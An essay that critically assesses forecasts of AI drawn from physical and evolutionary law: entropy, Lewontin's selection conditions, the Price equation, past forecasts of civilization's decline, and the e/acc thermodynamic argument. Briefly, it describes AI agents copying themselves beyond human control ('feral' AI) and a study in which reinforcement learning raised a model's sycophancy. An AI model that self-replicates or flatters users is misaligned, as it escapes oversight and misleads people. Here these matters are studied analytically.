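# Arguments from physical and evolutionary law about the future of AI

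## What scientific laws can tell a forecaster

Arguments from physical and evolutionary law about artificial intelligence (AI) are forecasts that start from a law of nature, whereas most forecasts start from past progress or companies' plans. Most of these arguments rely on either the second law of thermodynamics, which concerns entropy, or natural selection. Some writers infer from the second law that ever more powerful AI is inevitable, and others that civilization must decline. Writers who start from natural selection infer that AI systems will become selfish, or that competition will erode human values. The practice is older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams based a theory of history on the second law in 1910.

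A law of nature holds whatever laboratories or governments decide, so a forecast that really followed from one would be worth more than any extrapolation. But people use the word "law" for several different things, and some are much less useful to a forecaster than others.

### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper drew the most useful distinction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945, and as a book in 1957). He argued against the belief that history follows a course that social science can discover and predict, and he thought this belief dangerous as well as mistaken. *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959) opens with Popper's dedication, which honours the people killed by fascist and communist movements that believed in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

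For Popper, a law is universal and conditional, meaning that a certain result follows whenever and wherever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. Two hundred years of population growth in a country doesn't guarantee growth over the next ten, because the growth depended on harvests, medicine and the wishes of parents, all of which can change. Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can explain them by combining laws with starting conditions, but a trend lasts only as long as those conditions do. In a passage that the website Farnam Street reprints, he accused John Stuart Mill and others of forgetting the conditions and so believing in "absolute trends", such as a general tendency of history towards progress.

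He applied the same test to evolution. Life on Earth is a single historical process, so a description of its course is a historical statement, even if many laws operate at each step. "Heritable variants that leave more copies become more common" has the form of a law, whereas "Evolution leads to greater intelligence" describes a trend found only in some lines of descent.

Popper also made a more ambitious argument, that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history because it is shaped by the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He allowed that many narrower social predictions remain possible. But the argument counts against any forecast that depends on inventions nobody has yet made, as many forecasts about AI do.

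Even a genuine law may be less useful to a forecaster than it seems. Some laws set a limit. Carnot's theorem, for example, implies that an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, but it can't be used to predict whether anyone will build the engine. Other laws give the direction of a change but not its rate, which can make them almost useless for forecasting. Thermodynamics favours diamond turning into graphite at room temperature and pressure, but the change is too slow to notice in a human lifetime.

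A law that gives a rate usually depends on a measured number. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) describes the evening primrose, in which pollen carrying one form of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes this advantage, the weaker form becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. This forecast is specific about timing, but the 2.7 came from observing primroses, not from a principle of biology. Lewontin added that we should almost never see such selection unopposed in nature. Selection that fast would already have eliminated the weaker form, unless selection on whole plants favored it.

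### Entropy and free energy

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts fit its overall state, and it is high when energy has spread out evenly. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. This condition matters because hardly anything a forecaster cares about meets it. For example, the Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space, and a data center draws electricity and vents warm air.

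A system that exchanges energy with its surroundings can become more ordered, as water does when it turns to ice in a kitchen freezer. To freeze a litre of water at 0 °C, the freezer must remove about 334 kilojoules of heat. The change in entropy is heat divided by absolute temperature, so the water loses 334/273, or 1.22 kilojoules per kelvin. If the compressor uses 100 kilojoules of electricity, the coils at the back release 434 kilojoules into a kitchen at 20 °C, and the kitchen gains 434/293, or 1.48 kilojoules per kelvin. Total entropy rises even though the water has become an orderly crystal. If the freezer used less than about 24.5 kilojoules of electricity, the kitchen would gain less entropy than the water lost, which the second law rules out.

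The freezer uses up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. At constant temperature and pressure, chemists write it as G = H − TS, where H is the heat content (enthalpy), T the absolute temperature and S the entropy. A process runs unaided only if it lowers G. Freezing water in a warm kitchen would raise G, so it happens only when something else supplies free energy. Electricity is nearly all free energy. After the freezer has used it, the same amount of energy remains in the room as slight warmth in the air, which can do almost no work. Animals use the free energy in food to maintain their own order in much the same way.

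The second law sets the minimum electricity a freezer needs to make ice, and it requires total entropy to rise in the kitchen as a whole. It doesn't determine when the ice will be ready or whether the amount of ice will grow or shrink. The law holds both for a powered freezer that keeps its ice for decades and for an unplugged one that soon starts to thaw.

### Natural selection and fitness

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause those differences. Together these conditions produce natural selection, which is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. Cultural inheritance would also satisfy the third condition, and two strains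 of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster.

Lewontin's 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, objected that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Lewontin's later version requires only that the trait be heritable. Godfrey-Smith also did not require variation to be random, and he saw no theoretical importance for biology in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. The definition can therefore still cover AI even though engineers redesign systems on purpose and customers pick the ones they like.

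The textbook site AI Safety Book judges that AI development is likely to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that it meets this minimal definition but question how much follows. In textbook cases of selection, traits are copied faithfully, with small changes, along separate lines of descent, whereas AI developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes start from scratch. AI does seem to satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but a forecaster can infer rather little from that.

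Fitness is the expected rate at which a variant gets copied in a given environment. It does not measure strength, intelligence or quality, and a fitness advantage can vanish when the environment changes. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When they added a substance that slows the copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

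How fast organisms reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that both split in two, with one type splitting sooner than the other. Both types have the same number of offspring per parent, but the faster one takes over the population.

At present, the relevant environment for AI consists largely of people with budgets. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. Descendants are the successors copied, trained or designed from an AI system, and together with that system they form a lineage. By this definition, a mediocre assistant is very fit if its evaluators like it enough to allocate a lot of computing resources to its descendants.

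### Domesticated and feral AI

Lewontin's conditions do not specify who controls the copying. Boudry and Friederich call AI "domesticated" if people control its copying and "feral" if it reproduces and undergoes selection without human control. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. Boudry notes the similarity in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

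An animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, whatever its temperament. According to an essay on the site Human Progress, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam.

Control can also be partial because selection and reproduction are separate. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots into four types by whether people select them and whether people help them reproduce. Software allows the same mixtures. For example, an agent might start copies of itself on servers whose owner still decides which copies keep running, making it feral in its reproduction but domesticated in its selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will remain hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. That criticism seems fair, and it seems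 to apply to the distinction between feral and domesticated too.

Control of copying does not guarantee a good result either, because whoever does the copying does not necessarily decide what it rewards. A breeder can select only on traits they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, and that this kind of testing is poorly suited to finding rare catastrophic failures.

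### The Price equation

A population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions without changing. In an example Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, twelve individuals have wealth scores of 2, 1.67 and 1.33, four at each level. The richest have the most children and the poorest the fewest, and children's wealth closely follows their parents'. But some children end up one level poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of the rich having more children. The next generation again has four individuals at each level.

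George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that keeps both effects in the account. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form, with a bar here for the average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait in a parent, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from parents to offspring. The parent's relative fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation, scaled so that the average is 1. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term, the average of Δz weighted by fitness, is the part due to transmission, meaning change between parent and offspring.

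In the derivation, each parent counts in the next generation in proportion to w, so the offspring average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), gives the change in the average, E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is by definition the covariance of w and z.

Take a population of 100 AI agents, of which half have some trait and fitness 1.2, and half lack it and have fitness 0.8. The 50 carriers leave 60 copies and the other 50 agents leave 40, so selection raises the trait's share from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that developers remove the trait from a fifth of the copies that carry it. They alter 12 of the 60, and 48 remain. In the equation, with z equal to 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest:

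- Selection: Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1.2) − (1 × 0.5) = +0.10
- Transmission: E(w Δz) = 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12
- Total: −0.02, so the share falls from 50% to 48%

The trait became rarer even though selection favoured it throughout. If the developers had removed it from one copy in six, its share would have stayed at 50%.

What happens after that depends on assumptions the equation leaves out. If the two fitness values never change and the developers repeat their one-fifth removal every generation, the share falls gradually and levels off at 40%. It stops there because carriers' advantage over the average grows as they become rarer, until it offsets the removal. To eliminate the trait, the developers would have to remove it from more than a third of the copies in each generation.

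Gardner acknowledges that the equation predicts nothing by itself. It is true by the definitions of its terms, and critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that the equation defines selection exactly and separates selection from everything else. It yields R. A. Fisher's theorem that average fitness never falls when it is applied to fitness and there is no change between parent and offspring.

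Because the Price equation assumes so little, it also applies to things that do not reproduce. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2025) uses it as a common notation for natural selection and the algorithms that train neural networks. He calls the resulting formula a law but says it is not an empirical hypothesis, so he is using the word broadly.

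*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tests the equation on a small language model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. The "population" consists of prompts paired with possible responses, and a response's fitness is the factor by which one training step changes its probability. The model answered arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, sometimes wrong, and earned reward only for being correct. The researchers tracked how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model's answers towards it, a form of sycophancy that was not part of the reward. Over 100 training steps, the sum of the equation's estimates closely matched the change in sycophancy they measured directly.

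Sycophancy was a correlated trait here, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection. The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each estimate uses the model's probabilities from both before and after the step. It confirms the accounting, but the estimates could not have predicted how sycophantic the model would become.

Many evolutionary arguments about AI consider only selection. They leave out transmission, the changes that arise between one generation and the next, and for AI this is a serious omission. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model populations that must adapt to a changed environment. Under selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare, because the behavior spreads only as fast as its carriers multiply. When individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned,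 that delay disappears. Developers retrain and edit their systems between versions, so a large share of the change in AI probably comes through transmission.

### Three questions for any such argument

1. Do the law's conditions hold? For the second law, this means finding the boundary of the system and what crosses it. For natural selection, it means showing variation, heredity and a difference in copying for the very trait at issue.
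2. Does the law constrain the quantity being forecast? A minimum number of joules per litre of ice is no estimate of how much ice people will make. A trait's advantage under selection is likewise no estimate of its future share until someone has also estimated what happens in transmission.
3. Does the argument slide from what happens to what ought to happen? David Hume complained in 1740 of authors who pass without explanation from "is" to "ought", and the vocabulary of evolution makes the step easy, because "fit" and "favoured" sound like praise. An agent with fitness 1.2 leaves more copies than one with fitness 0.8. Whether anyone should be glad of that is a separate question.

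## Earlier forecasts of civilization from entropy and evolution

Writers have used entropy and evolution to forecast society's future since the 1850s, and most of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Most of these writers were capable, and several noticed something true. Their mistakes are easier to see in an argument about coal or Roman farmers than the same mistakes would be in one about AI.

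### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

Henry Adams, a former president of the American Historical Association, believed that historians would have to learn physics. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he started from the phase rule of Willard Gibbs, a mathematical physicist at Yale. The rule is a law about quantities that a chemist can count. It is usually written F = C − P + 2, where C is the number of components in a system, P is the number of phases, and F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently while the phases stay in equilibrium. Ice, water and vapor are three phases of one component, so F is zero, and all three can coexist only at one temperature and one pressure.

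Adams admitted that Gibbs's "Phase was not the Phase of History." He kept only the idea of a substance that changes suddenly at critical points, and supposed that human thought was such a substance. He replaced pressure with "Attraction" and temperature with "Acceleration," and kept volume. He did not say how to measure any of these in a society, and left that to the physicists.

He also needed a rate of change. He first tried the comet of 1843, which sped up as it fell toward the sun, but he reckoned that society's power had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, faster than any comet accelerates. (His figure was much too high. By later estimates, world coal output grew roughly sixtyfold over the century, and total energy use, counting firewood, only about doubled.) Adams concluded that thought must be less material than a comet. He then took from electricity a "law of squares", under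 which the average motion in each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. The inverse-square laws for gravity and electric charge relate a force to a distance, and have no bearing on how one historical period compares with the next.

Adams applied the same rule in reverse to the length of the phases. His Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which he gave as about seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of √17.5, or about four, years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921." Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025. This is consistent with his rule, since a Mechanical Phase of 400 years would be followed by phases of √400, or 20,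 years and √20, or about 4.5, years.

Even someone who grants Adams his phases should reject this arithmetic, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit:

| Unit | Length of Mechanical Phase | Length of Electric Phase | Electric Phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades | 30 | 5.5 decades | 1955 |
| Years | 300 | 17.3 years | 1917 |
| Months | 3,600 | 60 months | 1905 |
| Days | about 109,600 | 331 days | 1900 |

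The series also continues past 1921. Repeated square roots approach 1, so a four-year phase is followed by one of two years, one of 1.4 years, and then an endless run of phases lasting about a year each.

Thought did not reach its limit in 1921, as Adams had forecast it would. By then most physicists had given up the ether, after which he had named his last phase, and within five years they had worked out quantum mechanics. His other date, 2025, comes from the same rule, though it may look prescient to someone who has watched recent progress in AI. Adams was right that energy use had sped up and that coal output was a way to measure it, and he wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing."

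### The second law as a law of decline

In the *Letter to Teachers* (1910), a small book he sent to American history professors, Adams appealed to the second law directly. In 1852 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had argued that mechanical energy everywhere tends to dissipate, and that the Earth must become unfit for people within a finite time. Adams thought this left his colleagues three choices. They could deny that the "social energy" they studied was energy, which left them without a subject. They could exempt it from physical law, which made them vitalists, who believe that life runs on a force of its own. Or they could accept that it had to dissipate like heat, and that society would run down with everything else.

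The historians could have denied that social energy was energy in the physical sense. An election uses food and lamp oil, but nobody can say how many joules of social energy it contains, and historians can study it without knowing.

Adams did state the law's condition, writing that the sum of energy stays constant "granting that the universe was a closed box." But societies and living things are not closed systems. He saw a contradiction between Kelvin's law and Darwin's theory because evolution seemed to him to raise "Vital Energy" with no compensating loss. The compensation comes from the heat that the Earth radiates into space, which carries away far more entropy than sunlight brings in.

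The philosopher William James replied in June 1910. He accepted the physics, including the eventual end of human history, but called the second law "wholly irrelevant" to history except for setting that end. He argued that the same flow of energy can do very different things. A dinosaur's brain may use as much energy as a man's, but the man's brain can issue proclamations and describe Chartres Cathedral. He compared human life to a hydraulic ram, a pump driven by the current of a brook. The ram raises the same amount of water for as long as the brook runs at all, and the value of that water depends on what people in the house do with it. James even thought physics allowed the second-to-last state of the universe to be the millennium, an age of perfect happiness. His answer seems right, and it is an equally good objection to the claim that the second law implies progress.

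The physicists' estimates of when the end would come also proved unreliable. According to the literary website Pseudopodium (2022), Kelvin calculated that the sun was less than 300 million years old, most probably 100 million, and would cool noticeably within a million years. He assumed that the sun had no source of heat beyond those he knew about, but it runs on nuclear fusion, is about 4.6 billion years old and has billions of years left. Adams also passed on the physicist Andrew Gray's 1908 warning that it would be the "height of imprudence" to count on the energy locked up in atoms, though the first nuclear reactor started up in 1942.

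### Brooks Adams and the energy of societies

Henry's younger brother Brooks had already published his own law in the 1890s. *The Law of Civilization and Decay* starts from the premise that animal life is one of the outlets through which solar energy dissipates. Since societies are a form of animal life, Brooks inferred that they must differ in energy. He argued that fear dominates scattered early societies and produces priests, soldiers and artists. As a society speeds up, it centralizes and greed takes over. The society stores surplus energy as wealth, often by conquest, then wastes it in economic competition until only moneylenders and very poor peasants thrive. It then either stagnates, as the Eastern Roman Empire did, or falls apart, as the Western one did. The survivors stay inert until "barbarian blood" brings them new energy.

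Brooks's first example was Rome. The small farmers who filled the legions fell into debt while away fighting, and their creditors could imprison or enslave them. This is a plausible account of how a republic might ruin its own army, but it doesn't require any theory of energy.

The theory also doesn't match the mechanics it borrows from. Brooks thought that a community's velocity was probably proportional to its energy and mass, but a moving body's energy is ½mv², so a heavier body with the same energy moves more slowly. This never caused him trouble because nobody could measure a society's energy, mass or velocity. When a society collapsed, he took the collapse itself as evidence that it had run out of energy.

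He also assumed that races inherit different amounts of energy. In *The Law of Human Progress*, the American economist Henry George pointed out that the most advanced peoples of his day had been "savages within historic times" and that many old centers of learning had since declined, changes too fast for inherited capacity to explain.

One of Brooks's forecasts came true. Loyal Books, introducing his *The Theory of Social Revolutions*, credits him with predicting in 1900 that New York would become the center of world trade, as Constantinople, Venice, Amsterdam and London had been before it. This is not much evidence for the law, which Brooks offered only as a suggestion, because anyone could have made the same forecast by extending the westward trend and looking at the size of the American economy.

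### Georgescu-Roegen, Rifkin and the entropy of matter

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist trained in mathematics, made a much better argument in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). He pointed out that the physical flow through an economy goes one way, whereas economics textbooks described production as a circular flow of money and goods between firms and households. An economy takes in fuel and ores and produces waste and heat, and nobody can burn the same coal twice. It therefore depends on a continuing supply of usable energy, which no amount of money can replace. *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, from CASSE, an organization that campaigns for an economy of stable size, defends this point and adds that these limits constrain an economy more as it grows relative to its surroundings. Both the original argument and this addition seem correct.

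Georgescu-Roegen (1977) then announced a "novel law of thermodynamics" about matter in *The Steady State and Ecological Salvation*. The law concerns closed systems, which exchange energy but not matter with their surroundings. The Earth is very nearly one. *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics*, a 2023 paper that still applies the proposed law, lists several versions of it: that matter in a closed system irrevocably degrades into an unavailable state, that complete recycling is impossible, and that no closed system can do work at a constant rate forever. If the law were true, even a stable economy powered by sunlight would eventually run out of usable materials.

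The second law does not imply this. Recovering one mole of a substance that makes up a fraction x of a mixture takes at least RT ln(1/x) of work, where T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. For copper scattered at one atom in a million at room temperature, the minimum is about 34 kilojoules per mole, or 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Scattering the copper a thousand times more thinly would raise the minimum by only half. A real process would use far more energy, because it would have to handle hundreds of tonnes of material for each kilogram of copper. That can make recycling prohibitively expensive, but not physically impossible.

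Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, also concluded that total recycling is possible if the system has an outside source of usable energy, such as the sun, and a large stockpile of inactive materials. The stockpile must be large because only a fraction of it can be recovered each year. If an economy discards a million tonnes of metal a year and can recover only 1% of its waste pile annually, the pile will grow to 100 million tonnes, when recovery matches disposal. The economy can then run on the same metal indefinitely, provided it had that much to begin with.

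Georgescu-Roegen was also pessimistic about solar power. In the late 1970s he described the solar technologies of the day as parasites on older ones, because he thought solar collectors could not supply enough energy to keep building more of them. Solar technology has since improved, and a modern panel typically generates as much energy as was used to make it within a year or two, and lasts for decades.

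The activist Jeremy Rifkin brought these ideas to a wide audience in *Entropy* (1980), written with Ted Howard and with an afterword by Georgescu-Roegen. Rifkin used the second law to explain inflation, crowded cities, failing schools and rising medical costs. But by "entropy" in a school or a hospital he meant only disorder or expense, and he had no way to calculate it. He also argued that industrial society was exhausting its energy base and would have to give way to a smaller, decentralized one. Part of this was a reasonable worry about oil after two recent price shocks, but world energy use has roughly doubled since the book came out.

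### Spencer's law of progress

Forecasts based on evolution were more optimistic. In *Preface to New Edition*, Brooks Adams (1919) recalled that his generation accepted "almost as a tenet of religious faith" that civilization moves steadily toward perfection. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer did more than anyone else to present that belief as a law.

In "Progress: Its Law and Cause" (1857), published two years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Spencer argued that everything develops from the uniform to the varied. An egg becomes an animal with distinct organs, and a tribe in which every man makes his own tools becomes a nation of specialists. He explained this by arguing that every cause has more than one effect. Lighting a candle, for example, produces light, heat and several gases. Complexity should therefore increase, and Spencer concluded that progress was inevitable.

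Spencer was right that trade and specialization tend to grow together, and that specialists come to depend on one another. But his principle that every cause has many effects doesn't explain organization, since dropping a vase also has many effects and organizes nothing. Nor does evolution always add complexity. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the guts their ancestors had. Spencer had found what Popper would call a trend rather than a law.

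Spencer expected peaceful industrial societies to replace warlike ones, and government to shrink, until society settled into equilibrium. In 1858 the physicist John Tyndall told him that for the universe as a whole, equilibrium would mean death. Spencer wrote back that the idea had staggered him and left him out of spirits for days. Later wars also counted against his forecast of peaceful industrial societies. In old age he denounced the Boer War as a return to barbarism, and in 1914 the most industrialized nations in Europe went to war with each other.

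Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. He opposed state relief for the poor, though not private charity, partly because he thought that hardship improved people and that they passed the improvement on to their children. Critics later called such views "social Darwinism," a label that covers people who drew incompatible policies from the same biology. Spencer opposed state interference in the struggle for existence, while eugenicists wanted the state to decide who had children. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, whom few would call a social Darwinist, used examples from nature to argue for mutual aid. If one theory can support all of these policies, they must depend on something besides the theory.

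### Huxley's and Moore's objections

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, surprised some of his audience in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893) by arguing that moral progress consists in resisting natural selection. He traced the opposite view to the word "fittest," which people hear as "best." If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and other humble organisms.

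In an introduction he added the next year, Huxley compared civilization to a garden. A gardener pulls up weeds that would otherwise spread and protects plants that would otherwise die. Huxley knew that the gardener is also a product of nature, but he argued that people can work against the evolutionary process that produced them. He didn't think success was guaranteed, since a garden goes back to weeds when the gardener stops. A critic could fairly reply that Huxley drew the contrast too sharply, because natural selection also produced parental love and the sympathy on which morality depends. That reply corrects his biology, but the fact that a trait spread is still not a reason to want it.

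The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked the inference from "more evolved" to "good" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if the two phrases meant the same thing, asking whether a more evolved thing is good would be as empty as asking whether a more evolved thing is more evolved. But the question makes sense, so the phrases must differ in meaning. Moore complained that Spencer switched between "more evolved" and "higher" without saying whether he meant them as synonyms. He also noticed that Spencer elsewhere judged conduct by the pleasure it brings. By that standard, being more evolved is at most a sign that conduct is good, and someone has to check that more evolved conduct does bring more pleasure.

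Philosophers still argue about Moore's test, because two phrases can refer to the same thing without meaning the same, as "water" and "H₂O" do. This objection doesn't help Spencer much, because chemists had to show that water is H₂O, and nobody has shown anything similar about goodness and evolution.

### The good of the species

Until the 1960s, many biologists casually explained traits as being good for the species. The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the idea explicit, and therefore testable, in a 1962 book. He argued that animals that breed as fast as they can will strip their food supply, so populations whose members limit their breeding should outlast the others. He suggested that gatherings such as the evening flocks of starlings let animals sense how crowded they were and adjust their breeding. He thought that early human societies had limited their numbers by custom in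 a similar way, and that farming peoples had stopped doing so.

But restraint has to survive within each population. Suppose that restrained birds leave two surviving offspring each and unrestrained birds leave three. If 1% of the birds are unrestrained at first, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds grows by half each generation, and the unrestrained birds become the majority in about 12 generations. The whole population may then go hungry, including the restrained birds, which gain nothing from having held back.

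The American biologist George C. Williams argued against Wynne-Edwards in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). One of his tests was the sex ratio. A population would usually grow fastest with many females and just enough males to fertilize them. But every offspring has one father and one mother, so in a population of 20 males and 80 females, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who produce more sons therefore have more grandchildren, which moves the ratio back toward equality. Most animals produce about equal numbers of each sex, as expected if selection acts on individuals. Lions provided another example in the 1970s. Males that take over a pride often kill the cubs already there, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner and so helps the males leave more descendants, though it doesn't help the species.

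Wynne-Edwards was right that selection among groups can work, if groups differ enough, if they die out or multiply often enough, and if selfish individuals rarely spread from one to another. People can also select among groups deliberately. The geneticist William Muir bred laying hens by choosing whole cages of sisters for how well each group did together. In results published in 1996, yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations, mainly because the hens stopped attacking each other. Williams and others instead overturned the assumption that a trait will evolve because the species would be better off with it.

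### Five errors

- Ignoring the law's conditions. Henry Adams quoted the requirement of a closed box and then applied the law to societies, which take in food and fuel every day. Kelvin's mistake was more forgivable, since the condition he got wrong, that the sun had no unknown source of heat, was one that nobody could check in his lifetime.
- Borrowing vocabulary without a measured quantity. "Social energy" had no unit, and neither did the entropy of a school. The simplest check is to ask how someone would find out that the quantity had gone down, other than by noticing that things had gotten worse.
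- Treating a trend as a law. Spencer did this with complexity. Such a forecast can still come true, as the one about New York did, but it deserves only the confidence that people give to other extrapolations.
- Choosing the wrong unit of selection. A benefit to the species, or to a whole civilization, explains why a trait spreads only if selection actually takes place among species or civilizations. Usually it acts much faster on the individuals inside them.
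- Treating a fact as a value. This error can survive after someone has fixed all the others, because even a correct forecast of what will spread leaves open whether people should help it or, like Huxley's gardener, pull it up.

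## The view that nature favours ever more powerful AI

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of technologists who want AI and the economy to grow as fast as possible. Its founders argued that the laws of physics favor this growth in a list of notes published in July 2022 under the pen names Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder of the chip company Extropic. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he described the movement as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." He was still discussing the physics in 2026, when Hsu interviewed him for a documentary film, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, whose chapters include "EAC Physics Framework" and "Accelerate or Die."

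### From energy to growth

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue in roughly five steps:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation, and the notes infer from it that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of it.
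2. Life is matter of this kind. Organisms that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of adaptation, because an animal that notices patterns can find resources without waiting for its descendants to evolve.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence, and it captures energy for the growth of civilization.
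5. People should therefore speed the process up, and should not insist that the intelligence of the future be biological.

The argument is most persuasive as a description of history. In *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems*, Moroz and Chong (2026) describe a series of levels, from self-copying molecules through cells, animals and insect colonies to technological society. Each level forms when systems at the level below cooperate, and each can use energy that the level below couldn't. Technological society, for example, can burn coal, which ants can't. Moroz and Chong suggest that the next level may be a civilization spread through the solar system, and they hold that a principle of maximum energy dissipation makes this progression physically necessary.

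### What England's theory compares

England's theory starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming a system as it changes, while it exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature T, and then playing the film backwards. Crooks compared the probability of the original sequence with the probability of the reversed one, in which any outside push also runs backwards:

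P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the forward sequence releases into the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times more likely than its exact reversal. A one-kilogram book sliding at one meter per second releases about 10²⁰ kT as it comes to a stop, which is why nobody sees a book absorb heat from the table and slide back.

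Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reversal, but a forecaster wants to compare different outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived an approximate equation for that. For two possible outcomes A and B of the same starting state, it has four terms:

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B.

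- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage.
- R is the probability that the outcome would run back to the start in the same amount of time. It is high when the barriers along the way are low.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by kT.
- Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

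If A releases 10 kT more heat than B and the other three terms are equal, A is about 22,000 times as likely as B. The word "exponentially" in the e/acc notes presumably comes from this relationship.

Energy from outside can lift a system over a barrier that it would rarely cross by random jostling. If that energy then escapes as heat, it isn't available to lift the system back. Changes that happen while the system is absorbing energy well therefore tend to last, and over time the system may come to look designed for its energy source.

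Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. An outside force makes the left barrier and the left state's energy rise and fall together, which keeps the barrier for the return jump constant. The particle mostly jumps left when the barrier is low, and the left state's energy is low then too, so the jump releases heat. With barriers of 10 kT, the particle is about 27 times as likely to jump left as right, averaged over a cycle.

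This kind of adaptation does not require reproduction. Perunov and colleagues suggest that sand dunes and hurricanes may be "well-adapted" in the same sense, and they cite experiments in which silver nanorods, assembling under colored light, came to resonate with that color. For systems made of things that copy themselves, they argue that their account coincides with Darwin's, because every act of copying must release some minimum amount of heat. The second step of the e/acc argument therefore has a basis in England's work.

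### England's exceptions

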